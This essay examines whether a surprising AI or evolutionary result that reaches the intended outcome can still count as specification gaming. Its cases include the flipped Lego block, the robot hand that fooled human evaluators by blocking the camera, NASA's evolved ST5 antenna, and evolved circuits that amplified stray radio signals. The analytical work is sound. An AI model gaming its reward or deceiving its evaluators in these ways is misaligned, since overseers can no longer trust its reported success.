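# Surprising AI solutions that reach the intended outcome, and whether checking the outcome rules out gaming

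## How the test for gaming treats a surprising success

Much of artificial intelligence works by search. People write down an objective, a program scores candidate solutions against it, and the search keeps and varies those that score well. In reinforcement learning, the candidate is an agent's way of behaving, and the score is the reward it collects by trial and error. An evolutionary algorithm ranks a population of candidates by their score on a fitness function, copies the best with small changes, and repeats. Neither method specifies how to solve the task, so the solutions often surprise the people who set it. Some surprises are welcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories from machine learning, mentions evolved antennas good enough to fly in space. In other cases, the system earns a high score without doing the job.

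Unwelcome surprising solutions are usually called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They use "specification" to cover the reward, the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards given along the way. The intended outcome is the end result that the people who set the task wanted, whether or not they wrote it down.

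The definition implies a test, which we can call the divergence test, for any result that satisfies the specification. The result is legitimate if it also reaches the intended outcome, however odd it looks, and gaming if it does not.

### The flipped block

The standard illustration comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017), in which researchers trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. Agents that received a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else did not learn the task, because random movements almost never end in a stack. So the researchers added partial rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it, and kept the reward of 1 for the finished stack.

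Popov and colleagues needed a measure of grasping that a program could compute. They used height, requiring the brick to be at least 3 cm above the table, which they assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it. While they were still designing the rewards, an agent turned the brick over instead of grasping it. This earned the grasping reward because they had calculated it from the wrong reference point on the brick.

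In Krakovna and colleagues' slightly different version of the story, the agent's reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. Flipping the block upside down puts its bottom face on top, so the agent meets the objective as written while the red block is still on the table next to the blue one. They write that a fuller specification would also require the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, and the top face to be above the bottom face, which no one would think to mention when asking a person to stack two bricks.

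This case, like every later one, involves an evaluator and an outcome check. The evaluator is the program, simulator or model that scores candidates during the search, here the code that computed the reward. It could not have caught the flip, because the mistake was in that code. An outcome check is any measurement, test or proof used to find out whether the task got done. It is independent if it does not rely on the score that the system was optimised against. For the Lego block, it could be as simple as looking at the table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward.

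The independent check covers more than the outcome itself, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows. The paper describes small grid-shaped test worlds in which the agent sees a reward function, R, while the researchers keep a hidden performance function, R\*, that measures what they want. They call a difference between R and R\* a specification problem. In one of these worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step, and a box blocks the way. The short route pushes the box into a spot from which the agent cannot move it back, while a longer route keeps that option open. R does not depend on where the box ends up, but R\* deducts five points if it ends up against a wall and ten if it ends up in a corner.

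Researchers can write down R\* for a toy world because they invented the world. Leike and colleagues point out that in real tasks R\* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that the designer has no more access to it than the agent does. Any outcome check is therefore a stand-in for the intended outcome, just as the reward is. It may be a much better one, but it can still contain mistakes.

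### Four combinations

The specification may be satisfied or not, and the intended outcome may be reached or not, which gives four cases.

| | Intended outcome reached | Intended outcome not reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification satisfied** | Ordinary success | Specification gaming |
| **Specification not satisfied** | Real success that the score misses | Plain failure |

An arm that picks up the red brick and sets it on the blue one within the time limit succeeds in the ordinary way. An arm that waves about and touches nothing fails, but it isn't gaming, because it scores nothing. An arm that flips the red brick is gaming, because it scores without stacking the bricks.

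The remaining combination, a good outcome with a low reward, gets less attention. An arm might set the red brick squarely on the blue one a moment after its 7.5 seconds run out. The bricks are stacked, but the reward is zero. Real rewards come in degrees, so the same error can also appear as a wrong ranking. In the box world, each extra step subtracts a point, so R ranks the careless route above the careful one the researchers wanted. This kind of error is easy to overlook because a search discards low-scoring solutions and no one checks them for good work.

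Wrong rankings are also at the heart of the formal theory. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates a definition by Skalse and colleagues: a proxy reward is unhackable, relative to the true reward, if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Write J(π) for the return to expect from a behaviour π under the proxy, and J\*(π) for the return under the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if, for any two behaviours π and π′,

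J(π′) > J(π) implies J\*(π′) ≥ J\*(π).

The reward in the box world breaks this condition because switching to the shortcut raises J and lowers J\*. Citing the same work, the textbook adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

Hackability is a property of a reward across all available behaviours, whereas the divergence test applies to a single result. An agent can do exactly what people wanted under a reward that a stronger or luckier search would have exploited, so a good result is weak evidence that the specification was sound. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar warning that a very good algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution to a slightly wrong specification where a poorer algorithm would have stayed near the intended one.

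### Why surprise does not help

People who find a surprising result often look for a bug first. Surprise is a sensible reason to check, but it is very weak evidence of gaming.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 stories from researchers who run evolutionary algorithms. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. A researcher who had watched the Lego brick flip once would expect it the next time, but the flip would still be gaming. Surprise can also fade because of hindsight bias, which Lehman and colleagues describe as the tendency to overrate how predictable something was once one knows the answer.

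Two of their stories begin the same way but end with opposite verdicts. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator and found the problem there. When the braking force grew too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over and sometimes came out as zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, so a force that would have killed a real pilot received a perfect score.

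Babak Hodjat's case concerned a multiplexer, a logic problem in which a program must learn which of several input signals to pass on. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The experimenters expected to find an error in the fitness calculation, but when they tested one solution on every possible input, it was right every time. The solutions needed fewer rules because they used the order in which the logic engine evaluated them to do part of the task.

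Both results looked too good, and both depended on a quirk of the machinery that nobody had in mind when setting the task. A check beyond the original score distinguished them. Hodjat's group was better placed to check its result because a multiplexer has a finite number of cases, all of which can be tried. Feldt had no such list and had to find the fault by examining the simulator's workings.

Calling a result creative also doesn't settle whether it is gaming. Lehman and colleagues adopt a standard definition that requires a creative result to be both original and effective, but effectiveness depends on the measure used. Feldt's braking software was very effective by the simulator's measure, so it could meet this definition and still be gaming.

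### One spectrum and no dividing line

Krakovna and colleagues place desirable novel solutions and gaming at opposite ends of one spectrum, and say they have no objective way to distinguish between them. When the specification is right, they write, an agent's creativity produces a desirable novel solution. Their example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. The same creativity produces something like the flipped block when the specification is wrong.

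This seems to conflict with their own definition, which looks like a yes-or-no test, but the two can be reconciled. Their spectrum runs from low to high correctness of the specification, and how correct a specification is depends on what people wanted, which those people may have only partly worked out. The definition sorts results cleanly once the intended outcome is fully stated, but stating it takes judgement, and there is no objective method for doing so. Krakovna's earlier post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced her master list of cases, had already called specification gaming "a somewhat vague category", meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not for solutions that are merely suboptimal.

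Whether a surprising success counts as gaming can depend on how the intended outcome is stated, as two cases from Lehman and colleagues show. In one, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk in as many different ways as possible, including without its feet ever touching the ground, which they thought impossible. The search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, and Lehman and colleagues classify this as a legitimate solution. In the other, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, then asked the search for ways to move a small box around a table. It found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper open and left the box held firmly. Lehman and colleagues write that this undermined the experimenters' intent, and they classify it as unintended debugging. The arm did move the box to a broad range of positions, so the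 search succeeded if that was the intended outcome, but not if the aim was to learn what an arm can do without grasping.

Under other definitions, a good outcome does not rule out gaming. Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms and describe an agent that finds "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", which moves the emphasis from the result to the method. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks for AI agents, goes further. It defines reward hacking as pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering work, and includes attempts that the agent later reversed or that the system blocked. An agent could therefore hand in a correct part and still have an exploit recorded against it. Classifying cases still took judgement, and the audit left eleven borderline cases uncounted, among them agents that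 had briefly edited a local build script.

### What a reached outcome settles

Under the 2020 definition, gaming means satisfying the specification without reaching the intended outcome, so a result that reaches the intended outcome is by definition not gaming. Whether a particular antenna or program reached that outcome is an empirical question. People infer the answer from a check, and a solution can pass the check without reaching the outcome.

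Human checks of the outcome can fail. In an experiment that both Krakovna and Dharna describe, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators judged this a success. If their verdict had been reported as the outcome, the divergence test would have classified the solution as legitimate. The researchers addressed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

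So the divergence test is only as reliable as the check it depends on. One reason for optimism, from Krakovna and colleagues, is that judging whether an outcome has been achieved is often easier than specifying it in advance. Another, from Dharna and colleagues, is that science has strong correctives in independent replication, mathematical proof, experiment and expert scrutiny. How far these reasons apply depends on the case, and four questions help to assess that.

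- Which outcome? Krakovna and colleagues compare gaming to a student who copies another's homework. The answers may all be correct, and if correct answers were the point, nothing is wrong. The copying counts as gaming because the teacher wanted the student to learn.
- Checked by whom, or by what, and did the check rely on the score that the search had been optimising? *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, asks that reports on reward hacking state what opportunity there was to inspect the tests or the scoring code.
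- Under what conditions did the check take place, and would the result hold under others? The same survey wants to know how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole.
- What did everyone leave unstated? For the Lego block it was that the brick should stay the right way up.

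## NASA's evolved spacecraft antenna

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), a three-month mission to test small spacecraft and their components. Each of its three satellites was 53 cm across and weighed about 25 kg. One component tested was a radio antenna whose shape came from an evolutionary algorithm. Carlisle, Webb and Slavin (2004) wrote in *Space Technology 5* that the antenna "looks rather like a small tree made from a bent paper clip". Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who ran the evolutionary search, describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

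Engineers can measure an antenna without relying on the program that designed it, and the ST5 engineers made several such checks. The first evolved design passed its tests, but NASA could no longer use it after changing the spacecraft's orbit.

### What the mission required

Each satellite had one antenna on its top deck and one on its bottom deck. NASA first planned an elongated orbit about 35,000 km above the Earth, with a 34-metre dish on the ground to receive the signals. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the requirements for an antenna in that orbit.

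The main requirement was for gain, which is how strongly an antenna sends or receives in a given direction compared with an ideal antenna that works equally well in all directions. Gain is given here in dBic, or decibels relative to an ideal antenna whose wave is circularly polarised (its electric field rotates as it travels). The ideal antenna has a gain of 0 dBic, while 3 dBic is about twice as strong and −5 dBic is about a third as strong. ST5 needed at least 0 dBic everywhere between 40 and 80 degrees from the zenith, the direction straight out from the deck. An antenna that is stronger than the ideal one in some directions must be weaker in others, so a gain requirement specifies where the antenna should be strong.

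ST5's antenna also needed a low standing-wave ratio, which measures how well an antenna accepts power from the cable that feeds it. If the antenna and cable are badly matched, part of the signal bounces back and interferes with the outgoing signal, making the voltage higher at some points along the cable than at others. The ratio is the highest voltage divided by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 means that nothing bounces back. It had to be below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency, 8,470 MHz, and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency, 7,209.125 MHz, which meant reflecting less than 1% and 4% of the power. The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 g and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide.

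Alongside these requirements, NASA issued a "desired" gain pattern of 0 dBic at 40 degrees from the zenith, 2 at 80 degrees and 4 at 90 degrees. The contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, designed a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound in a spiral, for the desired pattern. Lohn and colleagues say that this antenna did not strictly meet the written gain requirement, but that the mission managers accepted it because it came closer to what they desired. It is therefore an example of the neglected combination in the table of four, a good result that fails the specification.

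Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the evolved antenna for an award for machine designs that compete with human ones. Their entry states that the contractor's antenna, a helix, did not meet the mission requirements and that theirs did. This is correct for the written requirements, but they left out that the people who needed the antenna had been willing to use the helix.

### How the search built and scored an antenna

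The evolutionary team worked separately from the contractor. Drawing on experience with wire antennas, it limited the search to designs with four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next, so the algorithm had to evolve only one arm and the software made three copies.

Each candidate was a short program for building an arm, starting from a vertical feed wire 0.4 cm long. The command forward(length, radius) added a piece of wire and moved to its far end. The commands rotate-x, rotate-y and rotate-z changed the direction of the next piece. For example, a program that rotated by 30 degrees and then called forward(1.0, 0.032) added a wire 1 cm long and 0.032 cm in radius in the new direction. Programs could also branch, which produced forked arms.

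The algorithm started with 200 random designs and scored them in a simulator. According to a NASA announcement that SpaceNews carried, the initial design process took the computer about ten hours. The resulting programs contained unnecessary commands. The best one, for an antenna called ST5-3-10, has runs of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough to set the angle between wires. The score depended only on the finished antenna, so removing the surplus commands would not have improved it.

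The fitness function multiplied three numbers, and a lower result was better:

F = standing-wave component × gain component × outlier component

The standing-wave component is the product of the ratios at the two frequencies, with some adjustments. Any ratio below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so improving on that doesn't change the score. Above 1.15 for transmitting and 1.25 for receiving, the score rises three times as fast with the ratio. The gain component starts at 1. The simulator samples the gain every 5 degrees, in about 800 directions, and each sample adds a tenth of any shortfall below 0.5 dBic. The outlier component also starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 for each direction where the gain is below about 0 dBic.

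An antenna that does everything well scores 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21, the lowest and best possible score. If another antenna is equally good except in ten directions, where its gain is −0.5 dBic, each of those directions is 1.0 short of the 0.5 target. The gain component becomes 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, the outlier component also becomes 2, and the score rises to 1.21 × 2 × 2 = 4.84. Because the components multiply and each has a floor, a design cannot make up for weak directions by being excellent elsewhere.

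A second algorithm did not use building commands. It described an unbranched arm by the coordinates of its joints, using 12 numbers for four pieces of wire, and kept half of its 50 candidates in each generation. Its score added up the squares of every gain shortfall below 3 dBic but did not include the standing-wave ratio, so the team relied on later analysis and testing to find out whether its designs met the requirement for that ratio.

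### Testing the first design

The team knew that the simulator they used to score designs was wrong in two ways. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, too large to simulate for every candidate, so during the search the simulator treated it as an endless flat sheet of metal. Lohn and colleagues then re-analysed the designs on a metal plate of the satellite's real shape and size. The second problem was that nobody can bend wire exactly as a program specifies, so the first algorithm scored each design several times, with small random errors in the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. As a side effect, the designs tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

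The team built the best antenna from each algorithm. They tested ST5-3-10 at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose lining absorbs radio waves so that echoes do not spoil the measurements. This was an independent check because it measured the radio waves the antenna actually sent out. Lohn and colleagues report that the tests confirmed ST5-3-10 as "100% compliant" with the performance requirements.

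The claim is a little stronger than the measurements support. The measured standing-wave ratio was slightly above the limits, which Lohn and colleagues attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. They predicted that correcting the mismatch would bring the ratio within the limits. Their explanation is plausible, and they published the plot, but the evidence that the antenna met this requirement was partly a prediction.

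In the abstract attached to their 2004 award entry, Lohn and colleagues called both evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's helix, but Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) write in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* that both outperformed it. The contractor had aimed for a different gain pattern, so the ranking depends partly on whether one uses the written requirement or the desired one.

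### A new orbit

ST5 was supposed to launch as a secondary payload on another mission's rocket, but none was available in time. NASA moved the satellites to their own small rocket, a Pegasus XL, which could not reach the planned orbit. According to Carlisle and colleagues, NASA headquarters approved the preliminary redesign in March 2004, when the team was already well into building hardware. The new orbit passed over the poles at heights between 300 and 4,500 km. McMurdo in Antarctica had the best view of the satellites of any ground station, but it had a 10-metre dish instead of a 34-metre one.

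ST5-3-10 was undergoing flight-qualification tests at the time. The direction straight out from the deck had not mattered in the old orbit, and the original requirements did not cover it. The new requirements added a minimum gain of −5 dBic between 0 and 40 degrees from the zenith. ST5-3-10 had four identical arms evenly spaced around a centre, and the waves from opposite arms cancelled along the axis, leaving a null (almost no signal) straight out from the deck. Linden and colleagues write that this symmetry made the design unacceptable for the revised mission.

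The null came from the four-arm layout, which the engineers had imposed before the search began, so it was not a trick that the search had found. Lohn and colleagues had already reported in 2003 that the gain fell steeply within 20 degrees of the zenith, and they had called this acceptable because of how the satellites would face the Earth.

To fix the problem, the team limited the search to a single arm without branches, since branched antennas had been hard to build accurately. They also replaced the outlier component of the score with one for smoothness, which penalised variation in gain around the antenna, because the satellites would spin.

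The new gain penalty set a target and a lower "outlier" level for each angle. From the zenith to 80 degrees, these were 2.0 dBic and 0.0 dBic. For a gain g, a target T and an outlier level O, the penalty was:

- 0 if g is at least T
- T − g if g is between O and T
- (T − O) + 3 × (O − g) if g is below O

A gain of 1.0 therefore gives a penalty of 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. A gain of −1.0 gives a penalty of (2.0 − 0.0) + 3 × (0.0 + 1.0) = 5.0, because each decibel below the outlier level adds three times as much to the penalty. The software then multiplied the penalty by a weight that depended on the angle and the frequency. At the higher frequency, the weight was 0.4 near the zenith and reached 4.0 at 70 degrees.

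| Simulated gain (dBic) | Penalty before weighting | 20° from the zenith | 70° from the zenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| −1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |

This score was deliberately much stricter than the new requirement, to push designs well past it. An antenna with a gain of −4 dBic near the zenith would have met the requirement, but at the higher frequency each direction with that gain would have added 5.6 to its penalty. The engineers judged the finished antenna by the requirement itself.

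Changing the software and evolving a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7, took less than a month. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary of the work, reports that the team also built and tested two new prototypes within that month, and that one of them was approved for flight. Linden and colleagues report that ST5-33-142-7 met the revised requirements when tested in the Goddard chamber.

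By the divergence test, ST5-3-10 was a surprising success and not gaming, provided the intended outcome is what NASA wanted in 2003, an antenna for a high orbit and a large dish. The design met that specification and, as far as chamber tests can show, would have worked, and the later change of orbit did not turn it into gaming. If the intended outcome were an antenna that worked wherever ST5 went, ST5-3-10 would count as gaming, but so would the contractor's helix, which engineers had designed by hand for the same original orbit. The helix also had a sharp dip at the zenith, and Carlisle and colleagues judged that it would not perform acceptably with the dish at McMurdo. Nobody would say that its engineers had gamed their contract, so a standard that includes circumstances nobody foresaw cannot separate exploiting a specification from bad luck.

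The change of orbit shows how narrow a verified success can be. Every measurement of ST5-3-10 remained correct after the orbit changed, but it would have been a mistake to fly the antenna just because it had passed its tests.

### What flew, and what the flight showed

Before the change of orbit, NASA planned to fly evolved antennas on one or two of the satellites, as a backup and a technology demonstration. Afterwards, Carlisle and colleagues decided to fly them on all three, partly because the team had not yet built the flight versions and could redesign them quickly. The helix also flew, because the dishes of NASA's Deep Space Network were powerful enough to work with it from the new orbit and the project wanted to change as little hardware as possible. Carlisle and Webb wrote after the mission, in *Space Technology 5*, that each satellite carried a helix facing south and an evolved antenna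 facing north.

The best evidence for how such a pair would perform comes from ground tests. Because the two antennas on a satellite work together, Linden and colleagues tested different pairings on a mock-up of the spacecraft and measured their efficiency, the share of the supplied power that the antennas radiate. Two helices achieved 38%, one helix and one evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. Carlisle and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the extra circuitry needed to match the helix to its cable, which the evolved antenna didn't need. NASA flew the 80% combination. There is some doubt about which evolved design the figures describe, because the caption of the published gain plot names an antenna called ST5-104.33, while the one that flew was ST5-33-142-7.

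Little has been published about how the antennas performed in orbit. Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antennas "performed very well" and that operators used them extensively, but give no figure for gain or efficiency. They do give figures for other components, such as an experimental encoding chip that handled about 330 million frames of data without a bit error. They drew on a longer, export-controlled validation report, which may contain measurements of the antennas. Linden and colleagues infer from the mission's successful launch and operation that their approach was validated.

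The satellites had to send data home to complete their mission, so it is reasonable to infer that the evolved antenna worked. But each satellite divided its signal between its two antennas, so a working link shows that the pair was good enough. It does not show how much the evolved antenna contributed or whether it performed in orbit as it had on the ground.

Ground tests missed a fault on ST5. The satellites carried a small sensor meant to register the Sun as they turned. Like every other component, it had been through a full qualification programme, but in orbit it produced several pulses per rotation because of a circuit that nobody could adjust from the ground. Its maker reproduced the fault on a test unit, and the flight team worked around it. Nothing in the record suggests a similar problem with the antenna, but its published numbers come only from the ground, and a chamber test is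 a separate check from a flight.

### Allowing for the simulator's errors

Linden and colleagues say that evolutionary design can help wherever simulators are fast, accurate and capable enough. An imperfect simulator causes more trouble for a search than for an engineer who tests a handful of ideas. Its errors make some designs look better than they are and others look worse, so a search that keeps only the highest scorers will tend to keep designs whose scores are too high. This problem gets worse as the search tries more designs.

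The team's next project was an antenna element for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite that was to carry an array of 46 such elements. Each element needed a gain of more than 15 dBic straight ahead and more than 10 dBic up to 20 degrees to the side. First, about 150 evolutionary runs each tried up to 50,000 designs. The best design from each run then went through a search of up to 100,000 small random changes, and the best 23 of those went through another such search. In total, the three stages could have scored almost 25 million designs. Most of the final 23 came very close to the specification, and one exceeded it.

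The fitness function set targets of 15.25 and 10.25 dBic, each a quarter of a decibel above what the satellite needed. Linden and colleagues call this margin a "safety factor", included because simulation is never completely accurate. A quarter of a decibel is about 6% in signal strength, so the margin allows only for small errors. The first ST5 score also included a margin, with a target of 0.5 dBic for a requirement of 0.

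The formula seems to contain an error. As printed, it adds the smaller of zero and the target minus the gain. Because the search was looking for the lowest score, this would reward gain above the target and give no penalty for gain below it. The text instead describes a push towards the target that stops once the design exceeds it. The error is probably only in the paper, because the search produced a good antenna. A reader can correct it using the explanation in the text, which an optimiser running the printed formula would not have had.

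The score also left out one requirement, a limit on how much signal the element could send well outside its field of view. Linden and colleagues report that the search met it anyway, as a side effect of concentrating the signal straight ahead. Leaving out a requirement does no harm when improving the score also tends to satisfy it, and the designers had physical reasons to expect that here.

The team ran the winning design through a second, more accurate simulator and tuned it slightly before building the antenna. Its test results were "largely consistent" with the simulation. At that point, the mission's managers had not yet chosen between this antenna and one designed by a person.

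A safety margin works when the simulator is roughly right. It would not have helped Feldt, whose aircraft-braking simulator recorded a fatal force as zero. It also does not help when a design depends on a condition that nobody thought to vary, as with evolved electronic circuits that worked only in the laboratory where they evolved.

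## Evolved circuits that worked only where they were tested

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex began scoring evolved circuits on real hardware rather than in a simulator. A computer set up each candidate on a physical chip and used its measured output as the score, so a simulator fault like the one in Feldt's braking simulator could not inflate a result. But a physical circuit sits on one particular chip, in one room, near other equipment, and a search can produce circuits that depend on any of these.

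### Telling two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used evolution to design a circuit to distinguish two tones. The input was a square wave, which jumps between a high and a low voltage, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small identical cells. Bits written into the chip's memory set what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. The chip had 4,096 cells, but evolution could use only a 10 × 10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

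The task is difficult because a cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 0.1 milliseconds, at least 20,000 times as long. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock, or with a capacitor and a resistor, but Thompson provided none of these. He writes that many people thought the task would be impossible.

The search kept a population of 50 circuits. To test one, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the circuit and played five half-second bursts of each tone in a random order that changed every time. A device called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was:

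fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that only passed its input to its output would score zero. When he left them out, small differences in how the integrator handled the two tones gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them.

The corrected score was hard to game. The output lies between 0 and 5 volts, so its averages for the two tones can differ by 5 volts only if it stays high throughout one tone and low throughout the other, which is what Thompson wanted. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so the output could be high for either tone.

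The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the best one was nearly perfect, and its last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. As an independent check, Thompson also watched the output on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, and saw it switch cleanly between steady levels.

### Cells that led nowhere

Thompson then worked out which parts of the circuit mattered. He first traced every path that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program picked cells at random and fixed each one's output at 0 or 1. If the score fell, the program undid the change. Some cells had too small an effect for the program to detect, so Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare spikes.

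This left 32 cells, several of which had no path to the output. Holding one of those in the top-left corner at a constant value caused stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to another, near the bottom right, "degrades operation severely", even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

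In a later analysis, he and a colleague found that the unconnected cells lay on or beside the path of signals whose timing was critical. They also found that the output changed only when the input dropped from high to low. Within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output depended on how long the input had been high, yet they could not detect any activity in the circuit during the high period. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this behaviour. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged while the input was high.

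### Another place, another temperature

A circuit that relies on effects like these might not work anywhere else. Thompson tested this by moving the final population to a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old position lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back, its best circuit also lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly.

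The 1996 paper did not include a test of the circuit on a second chip. When Thompson later loaded the circuit onto a nominally identical chip, it performed worse.

He did test other temperatures, heating the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. During evolution, the chip's case had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency he tried above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below about 1.6 kHz. At 43.0 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts. At 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped briefly to 5 volts.

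The circuit generalised to many frequencies that had never appeared in its tests, but not to new temperatures. Heat and cold shifted the point at which it switched, because its timing depended entirely on physical properties that change with temperature. Thompson says that it worked perfectly over the 10 °C range to which the population had been exposed, and that no one could reasonably expect more.

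### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

In the second experiment, the score itself was flawed. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regularly repeating signal. The target was 25 kHz, and the circuit had to work without capacitors. Oscillators usually rely on capacitors for timing, but large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip, so manufacturers generally add them separately at some expense. Layzell used a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in many ways.

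Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so an early score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell then decided to reward the strength of any output, even noise. This is similar to the partial rewards for the Lego-stacking arm, and it carried the same risk. If the measured frequency f was above 60 Hz, the score was:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

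Otherwise it was just a, the average amplitude (strength) of the output. The lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings are f_min and f_max. Their ratio rewards steadiness, and the last bracket rewards closeness to 25 kHz.

The constant k converts frequency into volts, and the equipment was set so that 25 kHz read as 3 volts. If amplitude is also in volts, a steady 25 kHz oscillation with an amplitude of 0.1 volts scores 0.1 + 3 = 3.1. An amplifier that passes on an equally steady 0.05-volt signal from outside at the same frequency scores 3.05. The two scores are close because the formula has no term for where the signal comes from.

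The steadiness test was also short. Its 20 readings, taken 100 microseconds apart, covered 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

Layzell ran the experiment 20 times. Ten runs produced real oscillators, which came within 1% of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 0.1 volts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 0.01 to 0.05 volts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that some of these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. They do not say how many circuits did this, so the other ten runs may not all have produced radios.

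The radio circuits used the board's copper tracks, connected to an open switch, as an aerial. The board was so sensitive that in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near.

The radios are specification gaming under the divergence test because they scored highly but were not the oscillators the experimenters wanted. Bird and Layzell still value the radio highly because it is only the second device they know of to have built a new kind of sensor in a way comparable to natural evolution. That makes it worth a paper, but it is still specification gaming on the original task.

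### What the true oscillators depended on

Even the ten real oscillators were fragile. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, although the standard for success had allowed an error of only 1%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again after the computer set their switches again, whether the iron was on or off, but not if it set the switches in a different order.

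In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground, and they stopped working when he disconnected it. The check was independent of the score, but the circuits produced the output he saw only while the oscilloscope was connected. Thompson's oscilloscope also stayed connected throughout his experiment, and his 1996 measurements do not rule out a similar dependence.

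### Which conditions the outcome includes

Thompson's tone discriminator passes the divergence test if the intended outcome was a circuit that could distinguish the two tones on that chip, in that laboratory. This is a fair reading of his aim, because he describes the task as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, not as an application. He also wanted to show what evolution could do when free to use all of a chip's physical behaviour, so the circuit's reliance on quirks of the silicon was part of what he hoped to find.

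However, he also imagined a circuit like this decoding data sent over a telephone line. If a manufacturer had ordered one for that purpose, every measurement would be the same, but the circuit would need to work on thousands of chips, in warm and cold rooms. By that standard, the circuit met the specification without reaching the intended outcome, so it counts as gaming under the 2020 definition even though its score was sound.

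This standard is fairer than the one that would have faulted the first ST5 antenna for not suiting an orbit nobody had planned. A buyer might not think to mention a change in room temperature or a second chip, but both are foreseeable. Layzell's oscillators have a similar problem. Leaving out capacitors saves money only if someone can manufacture the circuit repeatedly, and a new set of transistors could shift the frequency by 30%.

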